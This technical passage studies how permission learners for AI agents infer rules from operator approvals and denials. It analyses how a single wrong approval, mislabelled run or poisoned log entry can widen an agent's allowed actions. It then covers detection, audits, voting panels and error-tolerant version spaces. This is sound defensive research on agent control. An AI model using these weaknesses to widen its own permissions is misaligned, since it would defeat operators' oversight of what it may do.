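*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns access rules during a staging phase, in which users give an agent legitimate tasks while the system records its tool calls. The system groups similar calls and derives a rule from each group, with a text pattern for the inputs and limits for values such as the time of day. It also permits only sequences of tools that it observed during staging. In effect, the system treats every recorded call as an approval and receives no denials.

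Abaev and colleagues assume that no misleading activity occurs during staging. They suggest removing rare inputs with a minimum-frequency threshold or having IT staff review them. A threshold can remove isolated mistakes, but it keeps frequent ones and may discard rare but legitimate requests.

One bad example could greatly widen the permissions a system learns. One published sample policy lets an agent read files between 07:33 and 20:25 because those were the earliest and latest times the system observed. A single unauthorised read at 3 a.m. in the same group of calls would move the start of the permitted hours to 03:00. Similarly, one false approval can make a conjunctive learner drop a requirement.

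The experiments used two applications, each with 60 legitimate tasks for staging, 40 more for testing and 10 misleading ones. AgentGuardian missed 2 of the 20 misleading tasks and wrongly blocked 8 of the 80 legitimate test tasks. When Abaev and colleagues ran the agents with smaller language models, planning errors entered the recorded traces and led to worse policies and less accurate detection. They did not quantify this loss or deliberately put a bad example into the staging data, so the experiments don't show how much harm a single bad trace does.

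*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with expert-written safety rules and edits them using agent runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It treats each run where the rules and the label disagree as a counterexample. It looks for properties that separate wrongly blocked runs from wrongly permitted ones and uses them to propose edits. It then keeps the edit with the best F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed unsafe runs. Across 291 runs, the edited rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 for code execution and 0.93 for simulated household robots.

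Ma and colleagues treat the labels as ground truth and did not test what happens when one is wrong, though they list the reliance on human annotation as a threat to validity. Their system is less brittle than exact elimination because it chooses edits by their overall score and doesn't have to fit every label. Its final rules still disagreed with a few labels.

A wrong label can still weaken a rule. Suppose someone labels a run safe although it deleted important files. The rule against deletion then appears to have raised a false alarm. AutoSpec may adopt an exception that removes this alarm without letting through any run labelled unsafe, because the exception improves the F1 score. People labelled the runs by hand in the experiments, but Ma and colleagues expect labels in real use to come from users who approve or reject tool calls, so approval fatigue could directly affect the rules.

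*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) updates an agent's safety system while the agent is in use. After each task, a language model reads a record of the run and the feedback on it, and may write lessons or permission guidance for later tasks. *SafeCoEvo* also periodically retrains a separate guard model that judges whether actions are safe. Over 1,024 tasks from two benchmarks, 14.0% ended in an unsafe outcome, compared with 24.1% for the strongest competing method that also learned from experience.

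The instructions to the language model call the benchmarks' official feedback the "ground truth". The model can store a lesson in memory after one task, but it can add a new skill, which is a reusable written procedure, only after the same failure occurs in at least three tasks. Cheng and colleagues did not test wrong feedback. Stored lessons are labelled "verified" on the basis of the official feedback, so a false verdict could produce a false lesson with the same label. The same verdict could then enter the guard's training data.

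Even with the official feedback, learning did not always help. A lesson can be right about the case that produced it and still cause harm in other cases. On 100 held-out tasks from one of the benchmarks, the fixed version of SafeCoEvo had unsafe outcomes on 17%, and the version with learned lessons on 23%. The rate returned to 17% after the guard had trained on experience from all 1,024 tasks.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) runs tool calls in test environments and uses the recorded outcomes to help determine whether each call complied with the policy. Every violation in its dataset uses a permitted tool, so a reviewer who looked only at the tool's name would miss it. Checking outcomes could expose a misleading description, but a person still has to judge whether the operator's policy allows the outcome.

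### Estimating the error rate

A designer can estimate η from a pilot phase before choosing a learner. The sample should come from requests that the learner sent to the operator, since these tend to be harder than average.

1. Draw a random sample of past requests. Show them to the operator again with the original information, but without her first answers. Wait long enough that she is unlikely to remember them.
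2. Ask a second person who knows the policy to judge the same requests without seeing her answers. Show him what each command does as well as the agent's description of it.
3. Where any two answers differ, have both people discuss the case and decide what the operator's policy required when she first answered.
4. Count the first answers that were wrong, and record the cause of each mistake. Count false approvals and false denials separately.
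5. Compute a confidence interval for the error rate.

Suppose the sample contains 200 requests, and the review gives these results.

| Result of the review | Requests | First answer wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator changes her answer: the first was a slip | 3 | yes |
| Operator changes her answer: the second was a slip | 3 | no |
| Operator changes her answer: her policy has changed | 4 | no |
| Operator repeats her answer: she misunderstood something | 2 | yes |
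| Operator repeats her answer: the request misled her | 1 | yes |
| Operator repeats her answer: the second person was wrong | 5 | no |
| All answers agree | 182 | no mistake found |

Six of the 200 first answers were wrong, so the estimate of η is 3%. Counting all 18 disagreements as errors would have given 9%. Relying on repeated answers alone would also have misled the designer, because repetition doesn't expose the misunderstandings or the misleading request. If slips occur independently at rate s, two answers to the same request differ with probability 2s(1 − s), so about half of the reversals caused by slips come from a slip in the second answer.

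The Wilson interval is a standard confidence interval for a proportion. For an observed share p in a sample of size m, its limits are

( p + z²/(2m) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/m + z²/(4m²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/m )

With p = 0.03, m = 200 and z = 1.96 (for 95% confidence), the interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. If errors are independent, the true rule has about a 76% chance of surviving 20 corrections at the lower limit and about a 27% chance at the upper limit. A sample of 200 is therefore enough to show that exact elimination is risky here, but the number of errors a more tolerant learner should expect remains quite uncertain.

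The designer also needs the rate of false approvals. Suppose five of the six mistakes were false approvals, and the true rule denies 34 of the 200 requests. The estimate of α is then 5/34, or about 15%, with an interval from 6% to 30%. At a rate of 15%, the operator has only about a 20% chance of correctly denying ten forbidden requests in a row. The overall error estimate of 3% is much lower because most of the requests were harmless.

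The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes that everyone in the review shares. Suppose the reviewers investigate 60 of the 182 undisputed requests in more depth and find nothing wrong. They can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 5% of the undisputed answers are wrong, so those answers could still contain more mistakes than the review found. The estimate also describes only the pilot phase, so the designer should repeat the review after a change of operator, agent or workload.

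Very low error rates are hard to establish. Exact elimination needs η to be at most one in 2,000 to be reliable over 100 corrections. To show that with 95% confidence, the reviewers would have to check about 6,000 corrections, 60 times as many as the learner would use, and find no mistakes.

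## Finding and undoing a wrong correction

Exact elimination can still work with an operator who sometimes errs if the designer keeps wrong corrections out of the log or finds and removes them later. Once every correction in the log is right, the true rule is back among the candidates and the safety guarantee applies again. The only sign of trouble visible from the learner alone is collapse, which happens when no candidate rule fits all the corrections.

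### What a collapse can mean

If every correction is right, the class contains the true rule and the operator's policy stays the same, then the true rule fits the whole log and the learner can't collapse. So a collapse means that at least one of three things has happened: a correction is wrong, the true rule is outside the class, or the operator has changed her policy.

Teaching materials tend to mention only one cause of a collapse. In an example about which articles a user reads, the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* attributes a collapse to a target rule outside the class. The teaching program *version space* likewise prints a message that the language is insufficient to describe the concept. The lecture notes *Concept Learning* treat a collapse as a sign of inconsistent training data, but they assume that the class contains the target. A permission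 learner's error message should list all three causes, because the learner's designer can't rule out any of them in advance.

After four corrections, the file agent has one rule left, "anything public", so it refuses to write private data in the sandbox. Suppose a user complains that this blocks his work, and the operator correctly approves the request. After this fifth correction, no candidate rule fits all five. The approved requests now differ in every attribute, so only ⟨?, ?, ?⟩ permits them all. But that rule also permits writing private data in production, which the operator denied in the second correction.

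The log fits all three explanations, so the designer can only find out which is true by asking the operator. If the true rule is "sandbox only", the third correction is wrong. All five corrections would be right if her policy were "anything in the sandbox, plus reading public data in production", which none of the 28 candidates expresses. They would also be right if she had wanted "anything public" at first and switched to "sandbox only" before the fifth.

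1. Show her the conflicting requests again, without her earlier answers. If she reverses one, ask whether the old answer was already wrong when she gave it. If it was, it was a mistake. If it wasn't, her policy has changed.
2. If her policy has changed, ask when, and check other answers from before that date. A slip usually affects one answer, while a new policy may overturn several.
3. If she repeats every answer, ask for her reasons. "Reading public data in production is fine, but writing there isn't" describes a rule that the class lacks. A reason that mentions something the requests don't record, such as the time of day, also points to the class.

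An operator can also repeat a wrong answer because of a persistent misunderstanding, so a colleague who knows the policy should judge the same requests before the designer rebuilds the hypothesis class.

### Narrowing the search to a few suspects

To decide which requests to show the operator, the learner can leave out one correction at a time and test whether any rule fits the rest. This is simple for conjunctive rules, because the learner only has to find the most specific rule that permits all the approved requests and check that it denies all the denied ones.

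| Correction left out | Does any rule fit the rest? | Rule left |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve: read, sandbox, public | no | none |
| 2. Deny: write, production, private | yes | ⟨?, ?, ?⟩ |
| 3. Approve, wrongly: read, production, public | yes | ⟨?, sandbox, ?⟩ |
| 4. Approve: write, sandbox, public | no | none |
| 5. Approve: write, sandbox, private | yes | ⟨?, ?, public⟩ |

This gives three suspects, corrections 2, 3 and 5. If exactly one correction is wrong and the class contains the true rule, the wrong one must be a suspect, because the true rule fits all the others. The test can't show which of the three is wrong.

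The learner should therefore never repair its log automatically. A plausible policy of rejecting any new correction that causes a collapse would here discard the fifth correction, which is right, and keep the wrong one. Leaving out the second correction would be worse, because the agent could then do anything without asking.

Corrections 1 and 4 aren't suspects because other approvals share each of their values. Correction 3 is the only approval in production, and correction 5 is the only approval of private data, so leaving out either one restores a requirement. The list of suspects stays short even for a long log because, with two-valued attributes and at least three approvals, at most one approval per attribute can be the lone exception, and at most one denial can be a suspect. With 20 attributes, the operator would have to review at most 21 corrections.

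The operator may not have to review the suspect corrections. Leaving out each of the three in turn gives a different rule, and only "sandbox only" denies writing public data in production. If the learner presents that request and the operator correctly denies it, no rule fits the log with correction 2 or 5 left out, so correction 3 is the only suspect left. This takes one question instead of up to three, and the operator has no earlier answer to repeat from memory.

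The search works less well if she has made the same mistake twice. Suppose she believes that production is a simulation and wrongly approves the new request too. Correction 3 is then no longer the only approval in production, so leaving it out doesn't restore consistency. The suspects are now corrections 2 and 5, both of which are right. If she and a colleague confirm both, a single mistake can't explain the collapse, and the learner has to try leaving out pairs. *K-Version-Space Multi-Class Classification Based on K-Consistency Tests* covers the general test of whether some rule fits all but k of the examples. A log of 100 corrections has 4,950 pairs, which a computer can check quickly for conjunctive rules, but about 3.9 million sets of four.

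### Refusing when no rule is left

The code must test for an empty version space before it applies the unanimity rule, even if it stores only the boundaries S and G. When the version space collapses, both boundaries are empty, so "every member of S permits the request" and "every member of G denies it" are both true. Without the test, code that checks for permission first lets the agent do anything, and code that checks for denial first refuses everything.

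*Unanimous Voting using Support Vector Machines*, by Smirnov, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Nalbantov, includes the safeguard in its definition of the rule. The learner gives a verdict only if the version space is non-empty and all its members agree, and otherwise returns "unknown". For a permission learner whose version space has become empty, "unknown" has to mean that the agent stops acting alone and the designer receives an alert.

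The five corrections above make a good test case. After loading them, the programmer can submit a request to write private data in production. A faulty learner will permit it, although it is the only request the operator explicitly denied.

### Why the learner must keep its log

Once the designer has found the wrong correction, the learner has to undo it by bringing back the rules that the correction deleted, except those that conflict with other corrections. The boundaries don't contain enough information to do this.

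After the first four corrections, S and G both contain only ⟨?, ?, public⟩. Suppose a second log has the same four corrections and an approval for writing public data in production. It produces the same boundaries. Removing correction 3 from the first log leaves three rules, including the true one. Removing it from the second log changes nothing, because the other production approval still rules out "sandbox only". A learner that has stored only the boundaries can't determine which result is right.

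Smirnov, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and van den Herik, in *One-sided instance-based boundary sets*, call this problem instance retraction and describe it as difficult for version spaces. They propose special boundary representations that make retraction efficient. Hirsh (1992) offers a partial solution in *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces*, which keeps S but replaces G with a list of the negative examples. For conjunctive rules, the learner could then undo a denial by deleting it from the list. To undo an approval, it would also need a list of the approvals.

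The simplest solution is to keep the whole log instead of boundary sets. *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 1997) shows that a learner can carry out most version-space operations directly on the data if it can efficiently decide whether any rule in the class fits a given set of labelled examples (the consistency problem). For a new request x, the learner runs up to three such tests.

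1. Test the log as it stands. If no rule fits, the learner has collapsed, so the agent must not act alone.
2. Add a denial of x to a copy of the log. If no rule fits the copy, every remaining rule permits x, and the agent may act.
3. Otherwise, add an approval of x to a fresh copy. If no rule fits, every remaining rule denies x, and the learner refuses. If some rule does fit, the remaining rules disagree, and the learner asks the operator.

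Step 1 is essential because adding a denial of x to a collapsed log still leaves no rule that fits, so a learner that started with step 2 would permit everything. The learner can store the result of step 1 until the log changes, which leaves at most two tests per request.

For conjunctive rules, one test takes about n · d comparisons, where n is the number of corrections and d is the number of attributes. With 100 corrections and 20 attributes, one test takes about 2,000 comparisons, and the search for single suspects takes about 200,000. To undo a correction, the learner leaves it out of later tests.

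The log can also be far smaller than the boundaries. Suppose requests have 40 two-valued attributes. The operator approves one request and denies 20 others, each of which differs from the approved one in its own pair of attributes. A rule that fits the log must require the approved value for at least one attribute in each pair. G contains one rule for each way of picking one attribute from every pair, which makes 2²⁰ rules, about a million, from a log of 21 entries.

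The computation required depends heavily on the class of rules. Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (2004), in *Version spaces and the consistency problem*, prove that efficient version-space reasoning is possible if and only if the consistency problem has an efficient algorithm. They name several classes for which their approach makes such reasoning possible for the first time, including 1-decision lists and halfspaces, which extend the straight-line rules to any number of attributes.

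A 1-decision list is a sequence of if-then steps that each look at one attribute. For example, "if sandbox, permit; otherwise, if write, deny; otherwise, if private, deny; otherwise permit" expresses "anything in the sandbox, plus reading public data in production". A designer who learns from a collapse that the 28 candidates are too few could therefore switch to the larger class of 1-decision lists. But the example list fits all five corrections, including the wrong one, so a learner using this class would not have collapsed, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the mistake.

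Each log entry should contain the request as the operator saw it, her answer, the time, and whether she was answering a query from the learner. When the designer withdraws a correction, marking the entry as withdrawn is safer than deleting it, in case the withdrawal turns out to be wrong.

The designer also needs a record of what the agent did on its own, because repairing the log doesn't undo those actions. The learner can check each action since the mistake against the repaired log and list those it would no longer permit. The rest need no review if the repaired log is right. Smirnov and colleagues explain that wrong labels only remove rules, so as long as some rules remain, the learner still correctly classifies every case that the right labels settle by themselves. In the example, the agent's work on public sandbox data is fine, but someone has to review everything it read or wrote in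 production.

### Asking several people

The designer can prevent many mistakes by collecting several judgements of each request and recording the majority's answer. If three people each err with probability η, independently of one another, the majority is wrong when at least two of them err:

P(majority wrong) = 3η²(1 − η) + η³

At η = 5% this is about 0.7%. The next table shows how the true rule's chance of survival improves.

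| Judgements per request | Majority error | True rule survives 100 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 48% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 89% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 98% |

The extra work is smaller than it appears from the table, because the learner can stop asking once a majority of the panel has agreed. With a panel of three, the third person has to answer only if the first two disagree, so a request needs about 2.1 judgements on average.

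Alternatively, the learner can record a correction only if all three people agree, and otherwise refuse the request and record nothing. A wrong correction then requires three mistakes on the same request. At an error rate of 5%, the true rule has about a 99% chance of surviving 100 recorded corrections. The panel would disagree on about 14% of requests, so the learner would have to submit about 117 to record 100. However, people disagree most about borderline requests, which are often the ones that most need settling.

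Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, study majority voting among workers whose error rates differ. For n workers with average error rate η̄, they give the bound

P(majority wrong) ≤ 2 · exp( −n(1 − 2η̄)²/2 )

For a small panel this bound is very loose. With three workers and an error rate of 5%, it gives 59%, whereas the exact figure is 0.7%. The bound is more useful for showing how the panel for each entry must grow as the log gets longer. To get all T requests right with probability 1 − δ, the number of judgements per request must grow in proportion to log(T/δ).

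Heinecke and Reyzin conclude that using majority votes for the whole dataset is unwise. They take majority votes on a small sample, score each worker against the results, and have the best workers label each remaining example once. A company with several operators could find its most careful one this way. That operator would still make some mistakes, and Heinecke and Reyzin pass such answers to a learner that tolerates mistakes, not to exact elimination.

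### Mistakes that repetition doesn't remove

The calculations above assume that mistakes are independent. Asking one operator three times doesn't provide three independent judgements, since she will repeat any answer that rests on a misunderstanding. Heinecke and Reyzin assume that a worker always gives the same label to the same example, so their method needs different people to provide the repeated judgements.

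In the pilot sample of 200 corrections, only three of the six wrong answers were slips, and asking the same operator again can remove at most those three. The other three give an error rate of 1.5%, so the true rule has at most a 22% chance of surviving 100 corrections, however often she is asked again.

Colleagues who don't share the operator's misunderstanding can outvote her, but a misleading request may fool them all. If such requests cause errors at a rate of 0.5%, as in the pilot sample, the true rule has at most a 61% chance of surviving, even with a very large panel. To improve on this, the designer has to show the panel what each command does.

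Repetition also adds to everyone's workload, and the testers in the Hyrax report blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Three judgements are still more reliable than one with a 5% error rate, unless the extra work raises each person's error rate above about 13.5%.

### Auditing requests that look settled

Some mistakes will get past any panel, and the learner never queries requests on which all remaining rules agree. The designer therefore needs random audits, in which a person judges some of these requests anyway. The learner must also keep accepting corrections after only one rule is left. The *version space* program does this and still checks new examples for consistency after giving its answer.

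When the designer audits a settled request, an answer that agrees with the remaining rules deletes none of them, while one that disagrees deletes them all, which the designer notices at once. A wrong audit answer can cause a false alarm, but it can't remove the true rule without the designer noticing. At an error rate of 5%, the designer should expect about three false alarms in 60 audits of a learner that is working properly, so the suspect search should include the audit answer itself.

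Suppose the learner is wrong on a share w of the settled requests. If the audit answers are right, m random audits expose the problem with probability

1 − (1 − w)ᵐ

A 95% chance of detection requires 5 audits if the learner is wrong on half of the requests, 59 if it is wrong on 5%, and 299 if it is wrong on 1%.

The designer can also base the audit rate on how much damage is acceptable. If the learner audits each settled request with probability a, it gives an average of 1/a wrong verdicts by the time an audit catches one, including the one caught. At a rate of 2%, that is 50 wrong verdicts, whatever the value of w. This may be tolerable for reading public files but not for changing customer records, so requests that could do more harm need a higher rate.

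Testing the learner on its own log cannot replace audits. Smirnov and colleagues tested their learner on seven public datasets by leaving out each example in turn and predicting its label from the rest. The learner gave a verdict on 41% to 85% of the examples, depending on the dataset and settings, and every verdict matched the recorded label. Smirnov and colleagues suggest that these datasets contained too little noise to affect the results.

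But their test could not have detected such noise. If some rule fits the whole dataset, it remains a candidate when the learner leaves out one example, and it gives that example its recorded label. The candidates can therefore never all agree on the opposite label, even if the recorded one is wrong. The file agent's log of four corrections would pass this test without error, despite the false approval.

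As in the pilot review, the auditor should preferably be a second person who can see what each command does. The auditor shouldn't know the learner's verdict.

The designer can check for a wrong correction without waiting for a request that happens to reveal it. After every approval, the learner can list the actions that the approval lets the agent take without asking, and show someone the most harmful one before the agent takes it. In the example, the fourth correction let the agent write public data in production without asking. A colleague who knew the policy would have denied this, and the learner would have collapsed before the agent made its first unauthorised write.

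## Keeping rules that disagree with a few corrections

Audits and repairs help only after someone has found the wrong correction. A learner can instead expect some mistakes from the start. Its designer sets an error budget k, the largest number of wrong corrections the learner must withstand, and the learner deletes a rule only when the rule disagrees with more than k corrections. The rules it keeps form the soft version space. With H for the class of candidate rules,

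Vₖ = { h in H : h disagrees with at most k corrections }

When k = 0, Vₖ is the ordinary version space. The unanimity rule still applies, now to the larger set, so the agent acts alone only if Vₖ contains at least one rule and every rule in it permits the request.

### The guarantee with an error budget

If the class contains the true rule and at most k corrections are wrong, the agent never acts alone on a request that the true rule denies. Only the second step of the earlier proof changes. The true rule disagrees only with the wrong corrections. There are at most k of these, so the true rule is in Vₖ, and the agent can act alone only if the true rule also permits the request.

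The proof depends only on the number of mistakes, not on why the operator made them or where they are in the log. Even an attacker who knows the agent's next request and picks the k wrong answers to get it approved can't remove the true rule.

The file agent's log has four corrections, of which the third is wrong. With k = 1, six of the 28 rules remain.

| Rule in V₁ | Correction it disagrees with |
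|---|---|
| ⟨?, ?, public⟩ | none |
| ⟨?, sandbox, ?⟩ (the true rule) | 3 |
| ⟨?, sandbox, public⟩ | 3 |
| ⟨read, ?, ?⟩ | 4 |
| ⟨read, ?, public⟩ | 4 |
| ⟨?, ?, ?⟩ | 2 |

Reading public data in the sandbox is the only request that all six rules permit, so the agent may do this without asking and has to ask about everything else. Exact elimination let it read and write public data anywhere, including in production.

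The learner also asks about writing private data in production, even though the operator has already denied it, because ⟨?, ?, ?⟩ is still a candidate. A single denial no longer makes the learner refuse automatically. A designer who doesn't want these repeated questions can have the agent refuse any request the operator has denied, since refusing never exceeds its permissions.

Under exact elimination, the fifth correction, an approval for writing private data in the sandbox, left no rules. With k = 1, three rules remain: ⟨?, ?, public⟩, ⟨?, sandbox, ?⟩ and ⟨?, ?, ?⟩. The search for suspects found the same three by leaving out one correction at a time. All three permit reading and writing public data in the sandbox, so the agent can keep working. If it then asks to write public data in production and the operator rightly denies this, only the true rule remains. The learner identifies this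 rule without anyone repairing the log, and the only correction that disagrees with the rule is the mistaken one.

The learner can recover similarly in the spending limit example. The true limit was 400 euros, but the operator wrongly approved 512, and after nine correct denials exact elimination arrived at a limit of 512. With k = 1, the same ten answers leave every limit from 0 to 513 in the set. The learner can then ask about 256, 384, 448 and 416 euros. If the operator answers correctly, only the limits from 384 to 415 remain, and five more correct answers narrow them to 400.

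### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea is almost as old as version spaces. The abstract of Mitchell's 1978 doctoral thesis, printed in Stanford Computer Science Department's *Most Recent CS Reports* (1979), mentions both detecting inconsistent examples and learning despite them. Later authors call his method for handling wrong information "multiple version spaces". A learner can, for instance, keep V₀, V₁ and V₂ side by side and move to the next when one becomes empty. Waiting until then would be unsafe for permissions, because V₀ can lose the true rule long before it becomes empty, as it did in the file agent's log.

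*Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency* (Hirsh, 1990) limits the size of each mistake instead of the number of mistakes. Data have bounded inconsistency if a small change to the description of any wrongly labeled example would make its label correct. The learner therefore also keeps rules that miss some examples by a small amount. If the true limit is 400 euros and the operator approves a purchase of 410, a change of 10 euros would make the approval correct. A learner with a tolerance of 20 euros keeps the limit of 400, however many such mistakes the operator makes.

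The same learner would lose the true limit after the approval of 512 euros, which is wrong by 112 euros. The method also doesn't suit an operator who overlooks the word "production", because no small change turns production into the sandbox. Hirsh presents bounded inconsistency as a special case of the general problem of inconsistent data. The method suits numerical limits that the operator judges roughly, but a permission learner also has to handle arbitrary wrong answers.

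Hong and Tseng (1997), in *A Generalized Version Space Learning Algorithm for Noisy and Uncertain Data*, drop the assumption that errors are small. Their learner keeps the i best rules in the specific boundary S and the j best in the general boundary G. Each rule in S has a count of the positive examples it includes, and each rule in G has a count of the negative examples it excludes. To rank a rule, the learner pairs it with the best compatible rule from the other boundary and computes

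confidence = F · (positives included) + (1 − F) · (negatives excluded)

The designer chooses F, the "factor of including positive instances", between 0 and 1. In the file agent's log of five corrections, the rule ⟨?, ?, ?⟩, which permits everything, fits all four approvals but not the denial, while ⟨?, sandbox, ?⟩ fits three approvals and the denial. If F is above 0.5, ⟨?, ?, ?⟩ ranks first. A permission learner would therefore need a low F, especially because most logs contain many more approvals than denials.

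Hong and Tseng's method also accepts uncertain labels, which could help an operator who isn't sure. Each label has a certainty between −1 and 1, and an approval with certainty 0.6 counts as 0.8 of an approval and 0.2 of a denial.

They tested the algorithm on Fisher's Iris data, which describe 50 flowers from each of three species. Over 100 random splits of the data, average accuracy approached 100% for one species and 94% for each of the other two once i was at least 5 and j at least 25. The overall average of 96% matched that of Hirsh's method, which requires a known bound on the inconsistency.

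We can conclude little about safety from this result. Hong and Tseng report no test with deliberately wrong labels, and average accuracy doesn't separate unauthorised actions from needless refusals. The algorithm also discards every rule below the top i or j, so it can delete the true rule even if the operator has made few mistakes. Larger values of i and j make this less likely but slow the algorithm down.

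### What a learner can certify

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) give the modern form of the guarantee in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*. Poisoning means corrupting a learner's training data to cause particular mistakes. Their learner returns each prediction with a robustness level, the share of the training data that can be corrupt without making the prediction wrong, provided the class contains the true rule. For a log of n corrections and a budget of k, the share is k/n.

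Their attacker can replace whole examples as well as labels. In a permission log, this would cover someone who swaps real entries for invented ones, as long as the number of altered entries stays within the budget.

Earlier defences mostly certified stability, meaning that a limited attack could not have changed the prediction. Balcan and colleagues point out that a learner that ignores its data and always gives the same answer is perfectly stable. A permission learner that always permits would pass such a test, so a designer considering a "certified" method should check that it certifies correctness.

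Their learner certifies a prediction exactly when all low-error rules agree on it, as the unanimity rule does on Vₖ. No learner with the same guarantee can certify more. If two rules in Vₖ disagree about a request, either could be the true rule, since up to k corrections may be wrong, so neither verdict is certain.

Balcan and colleagues also determine which requests the learner can still certify after the worst possible choice of k errors. These are the requests on which the true rule agrees with every rule that differs from it on at most 2k of the judged requests. Both directions of the proof give the factor of two.

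- Any rule in Vₖ disagrees with at most k corrections, and so does the true rule. The two can therefore differ on at most 2k of the judged requests. If all rules this close to the true rule agree on a new request, then all rules in Vₖ agree on it too.
- Now take a rule that differs from the true rule on 2k judged requests and also on the new one. An attacker can change the answers on half of the 2k requests to match the other rule. The log then contains k errors whichever of the two rules is true, so no learner can safely give a verdict.

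How many requests this leaves depends on the class and on the distribution of requests. For halfspaces with d numerical attributes, and examples spread evenly over a ball, Balcan and colleagues derive a bound. If r is the share of corrupt examples and ε a small allowance for the finite sample, then

coverage ≥ 1 − π√d · (2r + ε)

With nine attributes, 1% corrupt data and ε = 0.1%, the learner certifies over 80% of requests. With 5% corrupt data, the same formula guarantees only about 5% of requests. Even for a well-behaved distribution, tolerating many errors can leave little the agent may do alone.

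The guarantee also becomes empty if the class is too flexible. Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, address this by adding a measure of complexity. Their learner guarantees that a prediction is right if at most b examples are wrong and the true rule is simpler than a stated level. One of their measures, for rules on a single number, counts how often the answer switches between yes and no. In their example, with b = 0, the prediction is right if the true rule has fewer than nine switches. With b = 3, this holds only for fewer than four switches, and with b = 6 the learner can't favour either answer. A designer who widens the class after a collapse could use such a condition, but would have to justify assuming that the operator's policy is that simple.

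### Testing a single request

The learner doesn't have to list Vₖ. For a new request x, it needs only the smallest number of disagreements among rules that permit x and the smallest number among rules that deny x.

1. If both numbers exceed k, Vₖ is empty. The agent must stop acting alone, and the designer should receive an alert.
2. If only the number for denying rules exceeds k, every rule in Vₖ permits x, and the agent may act.
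3. If only the number for permitting rules exceeds k, every rule in Vₖ denies x, and the learner refuses.
4. If neither number exceeds k, the rules disagree, and the learner asks the operator.

As under exact elimination, the learner must not skip the first step.

Balcan and colleagues show how to get both numbers from any program that finds the rule with the fewest disagreements. To find the best denying rule, the learner adds n + 1 denials of x to a copy of its n corrections. Every permitting rule then has at least n + 1 disagreements, while a denying rule has at most n, so the program returns a denying rule. To find the best permitting rule, the learner adds n + 1 approvals of x instead. With k = 0, the learner can use this procedure to answer the same questions that Hirsh and colleagues answer with consistency tests.

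The largest budget for which the verdict is safe is one less than the larger of the two numbers. If the numbers are equal, no verdict is safe for any budget. In the file agent's log of four corrections, any rule that denies reading public data in the sandbox has at least two disagreements, so permitting that request is safe for k = 1. For the other seven requests, the largest safe budget is zero, and exact elimination gets four of them wrong. Because the learner can compute the largest safe budget for each request, the designer can require a budget of 1 for reading public files and 8 for deleting customer records.

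The drawback is that the learner must run two searches for each request. Blum and Saless consider this generally impractical even when each search is efficient, and they develop faster methods for some kinds of rules. One method handles rules that switch between yes and no as a single number increases, such as a spending limit, which switches once. The learner prepares tables that store the simplest rule for each number of mistakes to the left and right of every example. It then answers a new request in a number of steps proportional to b, without searching the examples again.

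Blum and Saless also study another measure, which prefers rules that keep a wide margin between approved and denied cases. They reduce this problem to matching pairs of nearby examples with different labels, and their learner can update an existing matching for each new request instead of starting again. They prove that the problem is NP-hard with three or more labels, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. A designer who adds a third verdict, such as "permit with supervision", may therefore lose the fast method.

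Conjunctive rules, such as those of the file agent, allow a much simpler test that uses only the approvals. The learner permits a request if each of its attribute values occurs in more than k approvals. This is safe because a true rule that denied the request would either deny everything, making every approval false, or require a different value for some attribute, making every approval that shares the request's value for that attribute false. Either way, more than k approvals would be false, which exceeds the budget.

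| Value | Approvals in the log of four |
|---|---|
| read | 2 |
| write | 1 |
| sandbox | 2 |
| production | 1 |
| public | 3 |
| private | 0 |

With k = 1, only "read", "sandbox" and "public" occur often enough, so this test gives the same permission as the full one. The learner only has to keep a count for each value, and it can check a request with 20 attributes in 20 comparisons. The test also tolerates any number of false denials, because it doesn't use denials. But it sometimes makes the learner ask when the full test wouldn't. After the six corrections that left only the true rule in V₁, the full test permits everything in the sandbox, while the counting test still makes the learner ask about private data, which occurs in only one approval.

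### The price of tolerating errors

The agent has to ask more often even if the operator makes no mistakes. If she had correctly denied the third request in the file agent's log, exact elimination would let the agent read and write public data in the sandbox without asking. With k = 1, eight rules remain, including ⟨read, sandbox, public⟩ and ⟨write, sandbox, public⟩. These two rules have no permitted request in common, so the agent would have to ask about every request.

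The learner permits less here than it did on the log with the mistake, because the false approval added support for the values "read" and "public". V₁ allows for an error whether or not one has occurred, so this budget can reduce the agent's permissions even when every correction is right. Blum and Saless make a similar observation about attackers who can only add examples. Such an attacker reduces the learner's coverage most by adding none, because each added example can only remove rules from the set.

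For any class of rules, k + 1 approvals of the same request are enough to permit it, because every rule that denies the request disagrees with all of them and drops out of Vₖ. In the error-free log, the operator would only have to approve each of the two public sandbox requests once more before the agent could do both alone. If some of her answers are wrong, she may have to answer more often, but 2k + 1 answers are always enough to decide the request if no more than k are wrong.

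The approvals can concern different requests. For the file agent, k + 1 approvals for reading public data in the sandbox and another k + 1 for writing private data there cover every value that a sandbox request can have. With k = 4, that makes ten approvals, whereas exact elimination would need two. Rare values take more approvals to cover. If only 2% of approvals concern private data, it takes about 250 approvals on average to collect five that do.

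Blum and Saless find the same kind of growth in their analysis of rules on a single number. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of right examples that suffices for a given coverage is proportional to b + 1, so moving from exact elimination to a budget of 4 raises that number roughly fivefold.

### Choosing the budget

If each of n corrections is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the budget is large enough with probability

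P(at most k wrong) = Σ C(n, i) · ηⁱ · (1 − η)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i corrections from n. The next table gives the smallest budget that covers the errors in a log of 100 corrections with a probability of at least 99%.

| Error rate | Expected errors | Budget k | Probability that k is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 1 | 4 | 99.7% |
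| 3% | 3 | 8 | 99.7% |
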